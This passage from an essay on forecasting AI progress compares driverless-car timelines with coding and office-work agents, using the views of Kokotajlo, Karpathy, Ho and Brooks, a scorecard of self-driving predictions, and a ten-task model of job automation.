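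Kokotajlo's readers pointed out that the mileage of Cruise's robotaxis was growing about tenfold a year, and one projected that the total would reach nearly a trillion miles by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo conceded that robotaxis were easier than he had thought. Then the *New York Times* reported that Cruise employed 1.5 workers per car, who stepped in every 2.5 to 5 miles, and he went back to his original view. General Motors closed the service in December 2024 (Brooks, 2026, *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*). By November 2026 Waymo was providing about 70,000 rides a day, a fourteenth of Kokotajlo's mark, and was using remote helpers to do it.

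In another copy of the discussion of *If AGI is imminent, why can't I hail a robotaxi?*, a reader answers that people in San Francisco, Phoenix and Wuhan could already hail one, and that only politics and regulation prevented wider service. Regulation does delay driverless cars for reasons unrelated to their ability. California's freeway order, however, was a response to the cars' repeated mistakes in closed lanes.

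### From coding to the rest of office work

The optimistic inference from coding is that agents should be able to do most office tasks, because they can complete software tasks that take a person several hours and most office tasks take less time. This inference assumes the transfer claim and a version of the one-scale claim in which human working time measures difficulty for every kind of office work.

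Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, tested this against everyday experience when the best AI time horizon on software tasks was about an hour. People were still writing emails, most of which take much less than an hour. He also cited a rough calculation by Tamay Besiroglu, who applied the time-horizon method to chess. It suggested that computers had horizons of hours or days in the early 1990s, when they couldn't have done an hour of office work. On OSWorld, a benchmark of computer tasks, people scored about 73% and typically needed under two minutes per task, while the best AI systems of May 2025 scored just over 40%.

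Plentiful code and automatic checks help explain why coding is ahead. Emails can't be tested by running them, as code can. Whether a reply to a job offer was good depends on what the sender wanted, and the sender may not find out for months.

Ho went through emails he had received and asked what had kept AI from handling them. Mostly it lacked information, such as what two people had said at an earlier meeting or what he wanted from the exchange. A brilliant assistant on their first day would have the same trouble. Skill at coding is therefore weak evidence that a system can handle email, and failure to take over someone's inbox is weak evidence that it lacks intelligence. Dividing the work into small pieces doesn't solve the problem. Ho points out that if it did, a system that could do every one-second task could run the whole economy, which is absurd because each piece depends on what came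 before it.

Progress in coding is still some evidence about progress in office work, because scores on text benchmarks largely rise together and the same language models do both kinds of work. In the discussion of Ho's post, a METR researcher predicted that economically useful tasks would be harder than benchmarks by a constant factor, but that performance on them would improve at a similar rate. Another commenter expected slower improvement. If the time horizon for office work is 64 times shorter than for coding, it will reach coding's present level in two years if it doubles every four months. If it doubles every eight months, it will take four years, and coding may be much further ahead by then. Researchers need to measure the gap repeatedly to find out whether it is growing.

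Even complete success at remote work would cover only a minority of the tasks in the US economy. Ho cites an estimate that people can do about 35% of them remotely.

### From the history of driverless cars to coding agents

Karpathy uses driving to forecast how long agents will take to develop, not whether they can succeed. In his October 2025 interview with Patel, he predicted a "decade of agents", meaning agents that are something like an employee or intern you would hire. He based the forecast partly on the long gap he had seen between demonstration and product in driving.

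This inference assumes that coding requires about as many nines of reliability as driving, and that each nine takes about as long to gain in both. It does not assume a single scale of general intelligence or a minimum level of it for either task.

"As long as driverless cars took" could mean about 12 years or well over 40, depending on which events mark the start and end. A truck from Carnegie Mellon drove itself on roads in 1986, 40 years before Waymo reached 15 US cities. Karpathy's perfect ride was in about 2014, only 12 years before Waymo reached that point. He doesn't think the wait is over, because by self-driving he means a world where people no longer need a driver's license.

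Patel raised two differences between driving and coding that affect the cost of expansion. A car has to react immediately, which limits the size of its model. Each additional robotaxi is also another car to build, whereas another copy of a coding agent needs only more computing power. Cruise's robotaxis cost $150,000 to $200,000 each, according to the *New York Times* report. Karpathy agreed that "bits are a million times easier than anything that touches the physical world." But he expected coding agents to face their own versions of driving's other obstacles, including insurance, legal liability and people who stop Waymo's cars by putting traffic cones on them. He also thought software might be harder in one respect, because driving is a single activity and software engineering covers many.

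The strongest reply is that coding agents can practice more cheaply and make most of their mistakes before their code is released. At Karpathy's pace of two or three nines of reliability in five years, two more nines would take about three to five years, but an agent would need to gain only one itself if tests and reviewers supplied the other.

By 2026, agents were writing much of the code at leading laboratories, so in one sense they had progressed far faster than self-driving cars. But programmers still directed the agents and reviewed their work, which makes the agents more like driver assistance, which also spread widely years before robotaxis. By Karpathy's own standard, the question is still open, because in October 2026 OpenAI's agents completed only about a third of four- to eight-hour research tasks on their own.

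### How the forecasts turned out

| Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Urmson, 2019: a few hundred or a few thousand driverless vehicles within five years | Right; Cruise alone had 400 in 2023 |
| Urmson, 2019: a handful of US cities in 5 to 10 years | Right; Waymo served 5 in 2025 |
| Urmson, 2019: everywhere in 30 to 50 years | Not due until 2049 to 2069 |
| Musk, 2015: "complete autonomy" by 2017 | Missed |
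| Musk, 2019: a million Teslas in 2020 that need nobody's attention | Missed |
| Musk, 2025: 500 robotaxis in Austin by the end of the year | Cut to about 60 within weeks |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with free choice of pick-up and drop-off in a major US city before 2032 | Waymo's San Francisco service looked much like this by the end of 2024 |
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028 | Likely to be right; Waymo was in 15 cities in September 2026 |

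Urmson made his first three forecasts in an interview with Slate, which Slashdot's *How Close Are We to Self-Driving Cars, Really?* (2019) summarizes. Brooks used only the last one. If he had used the date for the first few cities, the same argument would have shown only that AGI wouldn't arrive before 2024. A reader of Brooks's post also quoted Urmson as expecting tens of thousands of vehicles within five years, but Waymo had only about 1,800 in August 2025.

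Elon Musk has repeatedly missed his target dates for self-driving cars. Reuters (2025) reports that in 2015 he said autonomous cars would be available within three years, and that he has promised full self-driving almost every year since 2020. In 2023 he called himself the "boy who cried FSD", referring to Full Self-Driving, Tesla's name for its software. The research company Hudson Labs (2026) found 151 public predictions he had made about Tesla since February 2019. The first was that the software would have all its features that year, which it did not. InsideEVs reports that his plan to spread robotaxis across the US in 2025 failed, and CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s Missed Full Self-Driving Targets Are Even Wilder Than I Remembered* (2026) notes that his forecasts were still wrong that June.

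Like Musk, many other executives missed their forecast dates. Brooks keeps a chart of 20 forecasts that executives had made by 2017. By the end of 2025, 18 had come due and none had come true. These misses are evidence that executives overestimated their progress or had reasons to sound confident. We can't infer from them how much intelligence driving takes, because a company can also miss a date because of cost or sensors.

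Brooks has done much better, but he chose an easier kind of forecast. "Not before 2032" is right whether the event happens in 2033, in 2090 or never, so slow progress can't prove him wrong. He admits that eight years before that date, Waymo's San Francisco service looked like the one he had ruled out. He doesn't count it as a miss, because people help the cars remotely and the cars don't always stop where passengers want.

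The remote help is a fair objection. When a power cut darkened San Francisco's traffic lights in December 2025, Waymo's cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals, but they sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm that it was safe. The helpers fell behind, and waiting cars blocked intersections. Yet in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks decided in mid-2026 to accept services with remote helpers when judging his 50-city forecast. If he applied the same rule to the 2032 forecast, only the restrictions on where the cars stop would keep that forecast from being wrong.

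He was confident that Waymo wouldn't reach 50 cities by the end of 2027 because he expected it to have ten by the end of 2026 and couldn't see it growing fivefold in a year. It had 15 by September, so it would have to grow a little over threefold, which is still unlikely, but less so than he thought.

His record is also a direct test of how far knowledge of one field carries over to another. In 2018 he predicted that AI's next big thing would emerge between 2023 and 2027, and large language models did in 2023, but he says he had no idea what it would be. He had followed driverless cars since the 1980s and judged their progress better than most of the industry, but this didn't help him foresee that computers were about to become good at writing.

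### Ten tasks in one job

Suppose a job consists of ten tasks of equal length and value. They require levels 1 to 10 on a single scale, and AI rises one level a year. Suppose instead that nine tasks follow this schedule, but the tenth depends on a separate ability that takes 25 years to develop.

| Years from now | Share automated on a single scale | Share automated if one task needs a separate ability |
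|---|---|---|
| 5 | 50% | 50% |
| 9 | 90% | 90% |
| 10 | 100% | 90% |
| 25 | 100% | 100% |

A forecaster who assumed a single scale would be right for nine years in a row and then wrong by 15 years. Threshold models in economics can produce the same error if they assume the last tasks are just further along the scale. The difference matters to workers because when nine of a job's ten tasks are automated, one worker can do the tenth for ten times as many customers, but the employer needs no worker once the tenth is automated too.

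If all ten tasks depend on separate abilities, they needn't fall in any particular order either. An observer who sees AI do the sixth task then learns only about that task, whereas on a single scale the observer would also know that AI can do the first five.

Uncertainty delays full automation further. Suppose a job consists of ten tasks, each with a 90% chance of being automated by 2040. If one ability determines all ten, the whole job also has a 90% chance of being automated by then. If the tasks are independent, the chance is 0.9^10, or about 35%, and each task would need about a 99% chance for the whole job to reach 90%. The expected number of automated tasks is nine in both cases. Relaxing the single-scale assumption can therefore leave a forecast of partial automation unchanged while greatly delaying the date for the whole job. Real abilities are correlated but not identical, so the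 chance for the whole job is somewhere between 35% and 90%.

The slowest task to automate may need hardly any intelligence. According to Brooks, Waymo pays people about $20 for small jobs such as closing a door that a passenger left open. A taxi driver does this without thinking, but a car with no arms can't, however intelligent its software is. A powered door would remove the task, so a company can sometimes reach full automation sooner by redesigning the job.

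Kokotajlo suggests the last task could also come sooner if AI automates most of AI research first, as he expects, and then uses the faster research to master everything else. If research sped up fivefold in year 10, the tenth task's remaining 15 years would shrink to three. This speedup requires AI research to be among the tasks automated early, and it would help much less if road tests or a permit were holding up the tenth task.
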